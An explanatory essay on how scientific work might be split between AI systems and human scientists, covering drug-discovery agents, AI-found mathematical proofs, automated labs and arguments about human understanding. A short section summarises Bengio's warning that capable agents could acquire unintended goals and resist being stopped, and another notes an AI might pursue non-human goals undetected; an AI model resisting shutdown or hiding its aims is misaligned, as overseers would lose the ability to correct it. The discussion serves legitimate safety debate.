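# Dividing scientific work between AI systems and human scientists

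## Two ways to divide research between AI and people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out parts of scientific research that only trained people could do a few years ago. They read papers, suggest explanations, write analysis code, operate some laboratory equipment and draft articles. In mathematics and parts of computing, they also produce results that specialists had sought for decades. Universities, companies and governments therefore have to decide which parts of research to hand over to AI.

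Work can be divided between AI and people in two opposite ways. In the first, AI does frontier science, which is research aimed at new results, including choosing what to study and judging what the results mean. People do the rest. In the second, people keep frontier science, while AI does routine laboratory chores and takes over most paid work outside research, from office tasks to manufacturing and care.

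*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first division with a drug-discovery system that reads the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the data, while people do the bench work. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of sight loss. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and selected a strategy of finding a drug that makes certain cells in the eye better at engulfing debris. After reviewing about 400 papers, it listed 30 existing drugs to try. People tested the top five and uploaded the measurements. Robin analysed them and suggested a second batch, which included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that nobody had proposed for this disease before.

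Even in this case, people did more than carry out the experiments. They chose the disease and replaced the test material Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. Experts wrote the prompts, on which the data analysis depended heavily. The analysis also needed checking. Robin's put the increase in engulfing from ripasudil at 7.5-fold, while a human analysis put it at 1.75-fold. The smaller effect would make ripasudil a much less promising drug candidate, so someone has to decide which estimate to believe.

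In the second division, AI handles the paperwork, the code and the routine analysis, while people pick the questions and interpret the answers. Many laboratories already worked roughly this way in late 2025, when Anthropic (2025), a company that develops AI models, used an automated interviewer to question 125 scientists. The scientists mostly used AI to review literature, write code and draft text, and they came up with hypotheses and ran experiments themselves. One microbiologist described a bacterial strain that needed attention when the cells turned particular colours. A person had to see the colours to recognise them, and written instructions seldom covered them.

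Social scientists worked in much the same way a few months later. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used AI in their research, mainly to write code and edit prose, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser.) The respondents had volunteered for a study that offered access to a coding agent, so the share of all social scientists who regularly used one was probably lower.

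These habits reflect distrust of AI's output rather than a preference for the second division. The scientists Anthropic interviewed wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, but lack of trust was the main barrier in 79% of the interviews.

### The stages of research

Research seldom runs in a straight line, but it is easier to discuss as seven stages. Automation means something different at each.

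1. Choosing a question. An automated system would decide what deserves study, given everything else that the same money and time could buy. People nearly always do this themselves and hand the system a disease, a material or a theorem.
2. Forming a hypothesis. The system proposes a statement that a test could show to be wrong, for example that a certain drug makes certain cells clear more debris. Software can produce such statements in bulk. Nobody knows yet which are true, so the system has to rank them by how new and plausible they look.
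3. Designing a test. The system picks the experiment that would best separate the rival explanations. Statistical methods for this have existed for years, but as Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, point out, they search a space of possible experiments that people have laid out beforehand.
4. Running it. In computing, this means executing a program. In biology, it means robots that handle liquids, grow cells and recover when something spills.
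5. Analysing the data. The system turns raw measurements into an answer, and this involves choices on which experts differ, such as which cells to leave out of the count. Robin can run ten separate analyses of the same data and look for what they agree on.
6. Checking the answer. The system, or something outside it, establishes whether the result is true. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the matter.
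7. Writing up. The system drafts the article with its figures and citations. This is among the easier stages to automate, and a polished article can rest on weak work.

Musslick and colleagues name four obstacles that make some stages of research much harder to automate than others: poor or scattered inputs, computations that become too large, complicated hardware, and goals that nobody can define precisely. Choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, news and funding announcements, and there is no formula for a good question. Recording from a living brain has a clear goal but requires very capable robotics.

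Research also requires a skill that spans several stages, called research judgement or research taste. It consists of choosing problems, deciding what to try next, recognising when an approach won't work and knowing which results to trust. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of systems that mostly work in computing, separate this judgement from the tasks around it and hold that a system can go all the way from an idea to a manuscript without taking over the judgement.

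*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests asking four questions about any system: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who does the physical work and deals with its failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. For Robin, people chose the objective and did the physical work. Robin proposed experiments, and people selected from them. Robin and people shared the job of deciding whether the evidence supported the claim. The answers should also cover human work before and after the run, since a laboratory that operates unattended for a week may have taken months to set up.

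### Tasks, jobs and fields

A claim that AI has automated research may be about a task, a job or a whole field. A task is a bounded piece of work, such as fitting a given model to given data. A job is all the tasks one person is responsible for, and it includes noticing that a task was the wrong one to do. A field includes all of its jobs, plus a shared sense of which problems matter, what counts as evidence and how newcomers learn the work.

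The "research intern" at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows that an AI system can do many research tasks without yet being able to do a whole job. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

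*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) ranks AI systems from level 0 to level 5 by how much people take part in the research. At level 0, AI is an ordinary tool that does exactly what a user requests. A level 1 system does one bounded task. A level 2 system links several tasks, but people intervene repeatedly. A level 3 system runs whole cycles of experiments on a question that people have set. A level 4 system pursues a research programme, and people set only its broad goals, resources and limits. A level 5 system would find important problems itself and make discoveries without people, and only at that level could a field be called automated. King notes that the levels don't measure quality, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

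### From robot scientists to language models

Attempts to automate science go back almost to the first computers. The early landmarks in *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) include Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook, and DENDRAL, a 1965 project that used chemists' rules of thumb to work out the structure of molecules from measurements. These programs worked on what people gave them and could not collect more data themselves.

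King and colleagues built the robot scientist Adam to find out which yeast genes carry the instructions for certain enzymes, and reported the results in 2009 in *The Automation of Science*. Adam started from a logical model of yeast metabolism that people had written. It worked out which genes might be responsible, chose yeast strains and nutrients to test each idea, grew the cultures with robot arms and incubators, and compared the growth curves. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that had no earlier evidence behind them. The researchers repeated some of the work by hand and confirmed it. They also found strong evidence in the existing literature for six of the 20, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete. They called the new knowledge modest and advised keeping a technician nearby.

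A second machine, Eve, followed in 2015 and screened possible drugs. King sees it as the forerunner of the self-driving laboratory, which uses the results of one batch of experiments to choose the next without human involvement. A later example, A-Lab, made dozens of inorganic compounds in 2023, but other scientists questioned whether it had identified its products correctly.

AI's best-known scientific success came from prediction alone. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. King does not count it as an AI scientist because people defined the problem, chose the training data and decided what counted as success.

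Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code, allowed a single system to attempt more of the research process. In 2023 Coscientist searched technical documentation, wrote code and carried out chemistry experiments. In 2024 The AI Scientist went from an idea through code and experiments to a finished paper and a simulated peer review, all within machine-learning research. It is an early example of an AI research system, meaning software built on AI models that carries out several steps of research with little human help. Also in 2024, the Virtual Lab, a team of agents, designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Experiments validated the designs, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026).

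These systems appear to have had limited independence. King considers the insights from The AI Scientist largely incremental and closely tied to the code it started from. *ASI-Bench* (2026) cautions that people may already have fixed the aims, methods or procedure before such a system begins. Of the 24 systems Ding and colleagues examined, 21 had at least one known point where people were involved. Nine fed their results back into the next step, but only one used an outside physical measurement to choose the next experiment, and that one, a materials system from 2020, predates language-model agents. These counts are rough; when a second person rated a sample of the systems for autonomy from the abstracts alone, the two ratings agreed only half the time.

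By December 2026 AI systems were settling long-open problems in mathematics and computing, while in the laboratory sciences people still framed most of the questions and judged most of the answers. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) presented a system that reads the literature, forms hypotheses and takes minutes to run analyses that they say take people months. A scientist defines the question it starts from. Laboratory tests have confirmed findings from several systems, though Zitnik still finds the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "often anecdotal". King thinks no system yet matches the breadth, depth and independence of a first-rate human scientist. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a December review, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to problem framing,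 critical judgement and accountability even as AI does most of the exploring and testing.

### Why AI research is a special case

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It differs from other sciences in that its products can help with further research. Unlike a new glaucoma drug, which treats patients but doesn't help find the next drug, a better AI model can work on its own successor. If each generation of models did this, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable systems, which then do the same.

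AI companies already use their own agents heavily. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI R&D: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs grew considerably over the year. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agent-workdays measure effort, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than agent-workdays do. It still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

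*ZGCM-1* (2026), an account of building an open model for mathematics and web search, reports a similar split. Agents ran experiments and deployed models largely on their own, within objectives that people had set. They had far less freedom in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, and people approved every consequential decision.

### Four positions and four questions

The debate over who should do what has four main positions:

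- AI should do frontier science wherever it is able to, with people setting the broad aims and doing the work that remains.
- People should keep frontier science and give AI the other work, so as to preserve human understanding, which is the ability of a community of people to explain, check and contest a scientific claim and to pass that ability on.
- Who does research matters less than both of these views suppose, because most of what society stands to gain from AI lies in ordinary work.
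- AI may do research in other sciences, but companies and governments should limit the speed of automated AI R&D, a policy known as pacing.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is how much faster science moves when AI speeds up only some stages. That depends on the bottleneck, the step that limits the overall pace because nobody has sped it up. The second is which research judgements still need a person, and for how long. The third is whether automating AI R&D makes AI improve faster, or whether limited computing power and slow experiments hold it back. The fourth is whether a society can use AI throughout its ordinary work yet keep it out of research, since an agent that can repair a company's payroll software can also repair the code that trains the next model.

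## The case for letting AI do frontier science

Supporters of giving frontier science to AI think that new knowledge is worth more than almost anything else AI could produce, because someone has to discover a vaccine or a better battery only once and everyone can use it from then on. They also argue that if AI could find treatments sooner, insisting that people do the research themselves would lead to avoidable deaths. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths would save about five million more lives if it came five years sooner.

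Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has long said he plans to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade. He said AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or weeks.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed version of the argument. Amodei imagines AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, at the present rate, in five to ten years. He describes a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments and has them carried out by robots it controls or by people it directs, as a professor directs graduate students,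 and he objects to the common view that AI will mainly analyse data.

Amodei's estimate depends on his view that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He also thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of money or laboratory time. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects were often small ones that nobody had thought promising. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI model could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as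 fast, but he is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because for much of those 25 years nobody knew what the system was for. Experiments first showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses, and in 2011 biologists identified a molecule that the editing tool needed. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to do that work. The repeated success of a few people could also be explained by the money, equipment and good students that an early discovery brings. Amodei himself calls his predictions guesses.

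He has a better answer to the common objection that slow clinical trials will cancel out any gain in the laboratory. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a small benefit and weigh it against side effects. Drugs with large effects get through faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. If AI found more effective drugs, their trials would be shorter too, though a drug against ageing might still take many years to test.

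### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI wants to automate research on AI itself. According to Fortune (2026), it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that would also set its own research questions, whereas its "research intern" does tasks that people define. Letting AI choose what to study would be a much larger step than having it do longer tasks.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for building an automated AI researcher. It could make advanced AI cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit. It could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and on defences against dangerous AI. OpenAI says these benefits don't settle whether rapid self-improvement is desirable, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. It says the automated researcher would work under human supervision.

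### Who did what in the proofs of 2026

Supporters can now point to results as well as forecasts. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents solutions found by an internal version of its Astra model. The computation to find them would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices for a smaller model. People used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

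A far more famous problem was solved in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters rely on them. For about 90 years nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid can do this when a smooth outside force acts on it. In the solution, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

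On September 1, OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they decided to try a new, unreleased model on all the open ones. One of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, has four official versions. Two require a proof that the flow always stays smooth, and two a proof that it can break down. The staff gave the opposing versions to separate groups of agents. They also set some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that question in about 50 hours.

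That success persuaded the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other problems and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof 88 hours after the start. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

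The agents found the argument, but people decided where to concentrate the effort and when to share ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous and also as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI does not describe a run without that direction, so it is hard to say how much the direction mattered.

Human mathematicians had also done much of the earlier work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing solutions that break down under rough outside forces. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, then used several language models to extend the approach to smooth forces for the Euler equations. The rumour that reached OpenAI was about their unpublished work. OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the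 work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Credit remains in dispute, and Axios raises the wider problem that scientists may not feel safe using an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries.

In October OpenAI released many more results, most of which had needed much less steering. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at the equivalent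 of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The model did nearly all the work between people supplying the problems and independent mathematicians advising on how to release the answers.

The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Three is a small share of the 722, but one day is too short to find the errors in hundreds of papers, and hardly anyone could read them. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. A computer had checked that proof, but the computer scientist Scott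 Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without help from AI.

Results came even faster in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Leslie Valiant made this conjecture in the late 1970s. It concerns two similar-looking quantities calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Computing the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the bounds in the two proofs. Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations for the permanent must grow at least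 as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every fixed power of n, but they are still far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes.

A day later OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n^3 steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and researchers kept lowering the exponent. OpenAI's model had lowered it to 9/4 in October and has now proved that it cannot go lower. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the exponent would turn out to be 2. The result is good evidence that the models do more than fill in details of what experts already believe.

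University researchers can now get main ideas from a model too. On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier researchers had reached that speed only by using random choices, and doing it without randomness had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI"; the model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

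Other researchers kept more of the work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, credits OpenAI's models in its acknowledgement with help on some of the proofs and with drafting. Both papers appeared in the same field within weeks of each other, so the division of labour depended at least partly on what the authors chose to hand over.

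### From a proposed drug to a dish of cells

In biology, people still have much more to do after the AI proposes an idea. With Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the Gemini model, for example, work passes back and forth between the AI and scientists. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes Co-Scientist's use on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

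Researchers set the goal of finding existing medicines and other compounds that might work against leukaemia. Some of the AI agents generated ideas from the scientific literature, while others criticised, compared and refined them under a supervising agent. The agents could also search databases of drugs and proteins and use AlphaFold. The researchers picked some of the resulting candidates and tested them on four lines of leukaemia cells representing different subtypes of the disease. They included a line of non-cancerous cells as a control, since a compound that kills every kind of cell is of no use as a medicine. One candidate, KIRA6, worked best on one leukaemia line and less well on two others.

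This result was useful but early, since a compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may fail in an animal or harm a patient. In a separate study of liver scarring, researchers tested 25 drugs on small lab-grown models of human liver tissue. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that affect gene regulation, and two of them significantly reduced scarring. That is encouraging, but three drugs are far too few to show how often the system is right.

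Robin, the system that proposed ripasudil for sight loss, also recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with a compound related to its strategy, to help explain the compound's effect. Researchers did so and found increased activity in *ABCA1*, a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. They later saw the same change with ripasudil, which gave them a clue to how the drug might work but didn't prove it.

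### What autonomous laboratories change

People do the bench work in these studies mainly because they are good at handling the unexpected. A trained technician can work with an unfamiliar instrument, notice that a culture looks unhealthy and find a substitute when a material is hard to get, as Robin's users did with the fluorescent beads. A robot works well when the same few movements are repeated thousands of times, but for a study of ten drugs, setting one up can easily take longer than doing the experiment by hand.

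An autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory is worth its cost when the same kind of experiment has to run many times. Suppose cells need five days to respond to a drug, and a person needs two more to analyse the data and prepare the next round. Full automation would shorten the cycle from seven days to a little over five, but the larger gain would come from testing hundreds of drugs in each round instead of ten. Amodei similarly argues that experiments have a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove, but that many of them can run in parallel.

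Automation also changes what is left for people to do. They no longer pipette, but they still have to build, stock and repair the laboratory and decide which experiments are safe to run unattended. They may also stop looking closely at the samples, which makes mistakes easier to miss. Scientists who questioned whether A-Lab had correctly identified the compounds it made were doing a check that the automated process had not done well enough. If robots eventually do most of the bench work, people will be left to set aims, pay for the research and take responsibility for it. That is a much smaller role than they had in the Co-Scientist and Robin studies.

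### An AI that explains but does not act

Almost all the systems above are agents, and some researchers who want AI to do science think very capable agents are too dangerous to build. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best known. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he and his colleagues published in February 2025, warns that such agents could acquire goals nobody intended and resist attempts to stop them. It proposes a different kind of system, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

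It would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The system would not pick one favourite theory. It would weigh all of them:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Scientist AI would average the predictions of different theories, giving more weight to theories that are simple and predict the data well. Suppose two equally good theories explain why a drug works in a dish. Under one, the drug has an 80% chance of helping patients, and under the other, 20%. Scientist AI would answer 50%, while an ordinary language model might settle on one explanation and present it with confidence. Scientist AI would also treat a statement in a scientific paper as something to explain, since written statements can be false.

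Such a system could do a good deal of frontier science. It could propose hypotheses and work out which experiment would best distinguish between them, and people would decide whether to run it. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system as a safeguard for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

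A practical weakness of the proposal is that a system that only answers questions would leave somebody else to run code, exchange ideas and keep the work going for days, as the Navier–Stokes agents did. Users would be tempted to automate this work. A short program could query Scientist AI for the step most likely to reach a goal, carry out that step and repeat, and the combination would be an agent. The safety of the design therefore depends on controlling how people use it as well as on how it works internally. Scientist AI was also still a research plan in 2025, so it has no results to compare with the proofs that agents have produced since.

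### Whether mathematics is a special case

One objection is that the most impressive results come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where, as Zitnik describes, answers are easier to check than in biomedicine.

The October release shows how much easy checking matters. OpenAI published nothing on about ten of every eleven problems it had given the model, and those attempts used only computing time. A biologist who tested eleven drugs to find one that worked in cells would use weeks and a good deal of material. In clinical trials, failing that often takes years and exposes patients to treatments that don't help them. Easy checking also helps before developers give a model any open problems, because they can train it on a vast number of tasks whose answers a computer can mark, but they can't do this for the long-term effects of drugs.

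Supporters can fairly reply that mathematics is not the only field where results can be checked quickly, since much of software and AI research also produces things that can be run and scored within hours. They can also argue that finding these proofs took new ideas as well as fast search. Moshkovitz described the central construction in the Unique Games proof as completely new and bizarre, and a model that can invent such a construction may well have good ideas about cells too.

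Amodei goes further and expects AI to improve the tests, for example by developing laboratory models that predict more accurately how a drug will act in people. If that worked, biology would become more like mathematics. But researchers would first have to compare the new models' predictions with results in patients, which takes years for slow diseases. The objection is therefore a reason to expect the success in mathematics to spread more slowly to medicine, but not to think it never will.

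Easy checking does not help with choosing the question, which is also part of frontier science. Lean accepts a correct proof whether the theorem is pointless or as important as the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI's 4,000 problems came from people, and the famous ones were famous because mathematicians had spent decades working out that they mattered. Moshkovitz can imagine a future that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" and AI helps to check them and carry them out. People in that future would still decide much of what is worth proving, even though AI would do most of the proving.

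## The case for leaving frontier science to people

In December 2025, a panel at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, discussed how AI could replace people at every level of the scientific process. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who works on such methods himself, stood up and called this evil, as he recounts in *Please, don't automate science!* (2025). He said the room was full of young researchers who loved their work, and asked the panellists why they wanted to take away the chance to contribute to science. One of them asked whether he really preferred the joy of doing science to a cure for cancer. Togelius answered that people will cure cancer eventually anyway. Cutting them out might bring a cure sooner, but he did not think that was worth it "if that means we can never do science again".

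That answer is hard to defend if only the joy of research is at stake. Even a few years' delay to a good cancer treatment could lead to millions of deaths, and few people would accept that to let researchers keep work they love. Togelius also argues, more persuasively, that people should be in charge of their own progress. But a society could set the aims of research and let AI carry it out, and he doesn't explain why that wouldn't be enough.

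He accepts "weak" automation, in which people keep important roles, but rejects "strong" automation, which makes them redundant. Another panellist suggested that people could go on doing science as a hobby, as they still play chess although computers play it better. The comparison doesn't work well, because people can still win games against each other however strong computers are, but a scientist who rediscovers something an AI has already published adds nothing to what is known.

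### An argument that assumes AI is better

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) provides the explanation that Togelius leaves out. Hoda Heidari is a computer scientist and Aydin Mohseni a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so their case doesn't depend on people still being better at some of them. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They say people should use its answers, but that nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

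Their argument has four premises:

1. One indispensable aim of science is understanding, which is different from knowledge. A person can know that a theorem is true because a reliable source says so, but understands it only by grasping why it is true.
2. Understanding belongs to a community. No single scientist has to grasp everything, but people have to hold the parts between them and be able to check and contest one another's claims.
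3. Understanding has to last. An archive of correct results is not enough if nobody teaches the next generation to explain and question them.
4. Human interests decide which understanding is worth having. Facts alone cannot tell a society whether to study malaria or black holes.

Heidari and Mohseni derive a two-part test from these premises. The first part, human understanding, permits scientists to delegate a task to AI only if their community can still explain, defend and contest the results independently, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

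The test depends mostly on the first premise, and someone who thinks science exists to produce cures and useful machines can reject it. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to accept the premise: understanding is valuable in itself, people need it to notice and correct mistakes, and a society cannot govern itself if it cannot contest what it relies on.

The need to correct mistakes should persuade even someone who only wants cures. An AI system that has been right so far may make mistakes in a new field, or may not be pursuing human goals, and people who don't understand any of its work could not tell. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would be weaker if somebody solved the alignment problem and could prove it. Their case would then depend on the value of understanding and self-government, which is much harder to weigh against lives.

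### Three stages under the test

Heidari and Mohseni would let AI suggest any number of research questions, but would require a named researcher to answer for the choice, give reasons for it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. They don't require a person to have thought of the question, since nobody could check. Robin's users would probably meet these requirements, because they chose the disease and could decide which drugs to test.

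Many scientists already use AI at this stage. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Those exploring new directions often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea and asked for criticism or refinement. Scientists can still direct the research in both cases, but a researcher who always takes the first suggestion does very little of the directing.

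In the second stage, running the study, what AI can do depends on how researchers gain their understanding. In a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, researchers learn mainly from combining the results, so AI can search for papers and screen them. In ethnography, the method is to build relationships with people in a community over time, so an AI interviewer would produce a different kind of study.

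Heidari and Mohseni want people to make the final judgement in the third stage, interpretation. They also advise researchers to form their own view before asking AI for alternatives, because seeing its answer first can anchor them. The wide gap between Robin's estimate of ripasudil's effect and the human estimate shows why this is useful while AI makes mistakes. Their reason would apply even if Robin had been right, because a team that accepts a number without knowing how the system obtained it cannot defend that number to a critic.

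A laboratory could meet all these conditions and still have AI do most of its work. Heidari and Mohseni therefore support a milder arrangement than having people do frontier science themselves. They want people to keep the choice of aims, the final judgement and enough skill to challenge the AI.

### Verified and understood

AI may still produce correct results faster than people can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified when someone has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as repeating an experiment or running a proof through the proof checker Lean. It is understood when members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it.

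By this standard, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was verified on the day it appeared but not yet understood. Mathematicians faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their computer had checked more cases than any person could survey, and people argued over whether that was a proof. Mathematicians came to accept it partly because Appel and Haken had designed the overall strategy, and others could follow both it and the program. A proof found by AI may have no strategy that any person has understood.

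Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for unexplained results. Researchers should state in a paper whether anyone can explain why its result holds. They should also say when a later argument relies on an unexplained result. Funders should pay people to work out explanations, and universities should give them credit for it. This work should start with the findings that would do the most damage if wrong, or that many other findings depend on.

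The rules don't require people to work without AI. If Dana Moshkovitz, who read the Unique Games paper with AI's help, can now explain the argument to colleagues and extend it without that help, the field has begun to understand it. The harder problem is giving people enough time to understand new results. Heidari and Mohseni approve of companies releasing proofs a computer can check but disapprove of them releasing results faster than mathematicians can examine them, and OpenAI did both in October.

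### A cure that nobody can explain

The panellist's question about cancer is also the hardest objection to Heidari and Mohseni. Suppose an AI system designs a drug for pancreatic cancer, and nobody can explain how it works. In a large trial, 60% of the patients who take the drug are alive after five years, compared with 13% of those who receive the usual treatment.

Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors prescribe the new drug before anyone understands how it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium that way to treat bipolar disorder. The scientific record would list the drug as verified but not yet understood, and explaining it would become a priority. Patients would get it just as soon as if nobody cared about explanations. To that extent their reply succeeds, and it is better than Togelius's.

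If the cancer came back in some patients after eight years, doctors who knew how the drug worked would have a better chance of predicting who was at risk and what to try next. But doctors can manage a good deal without an explanation. They guard against lithium poisoning, for example, by measuring how much lithium is in the blood. The need for explanations grows with the number of unexplained drugs. Three hundred of them would make 44,850 possible pairs, far too many to test in trials, and pharmacologists predict dangerous combinations largely from what they know about how each drug works.

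The reply covers a drug that already exists, but the objection is also about how long it takes to find one. The search may take longer if people have to understand the methods and interpret the results than if AI works alone. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, and they also admit that explaining treatments that work takes money away from finding new ones.

They propose an exception for extreme cases, which would let researchers hand both the investigation and its interpretation to AI. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to approve it democratically, and the researchers would have to disclose it. Explaining the results later would be a priority, and people would still choose the aims.

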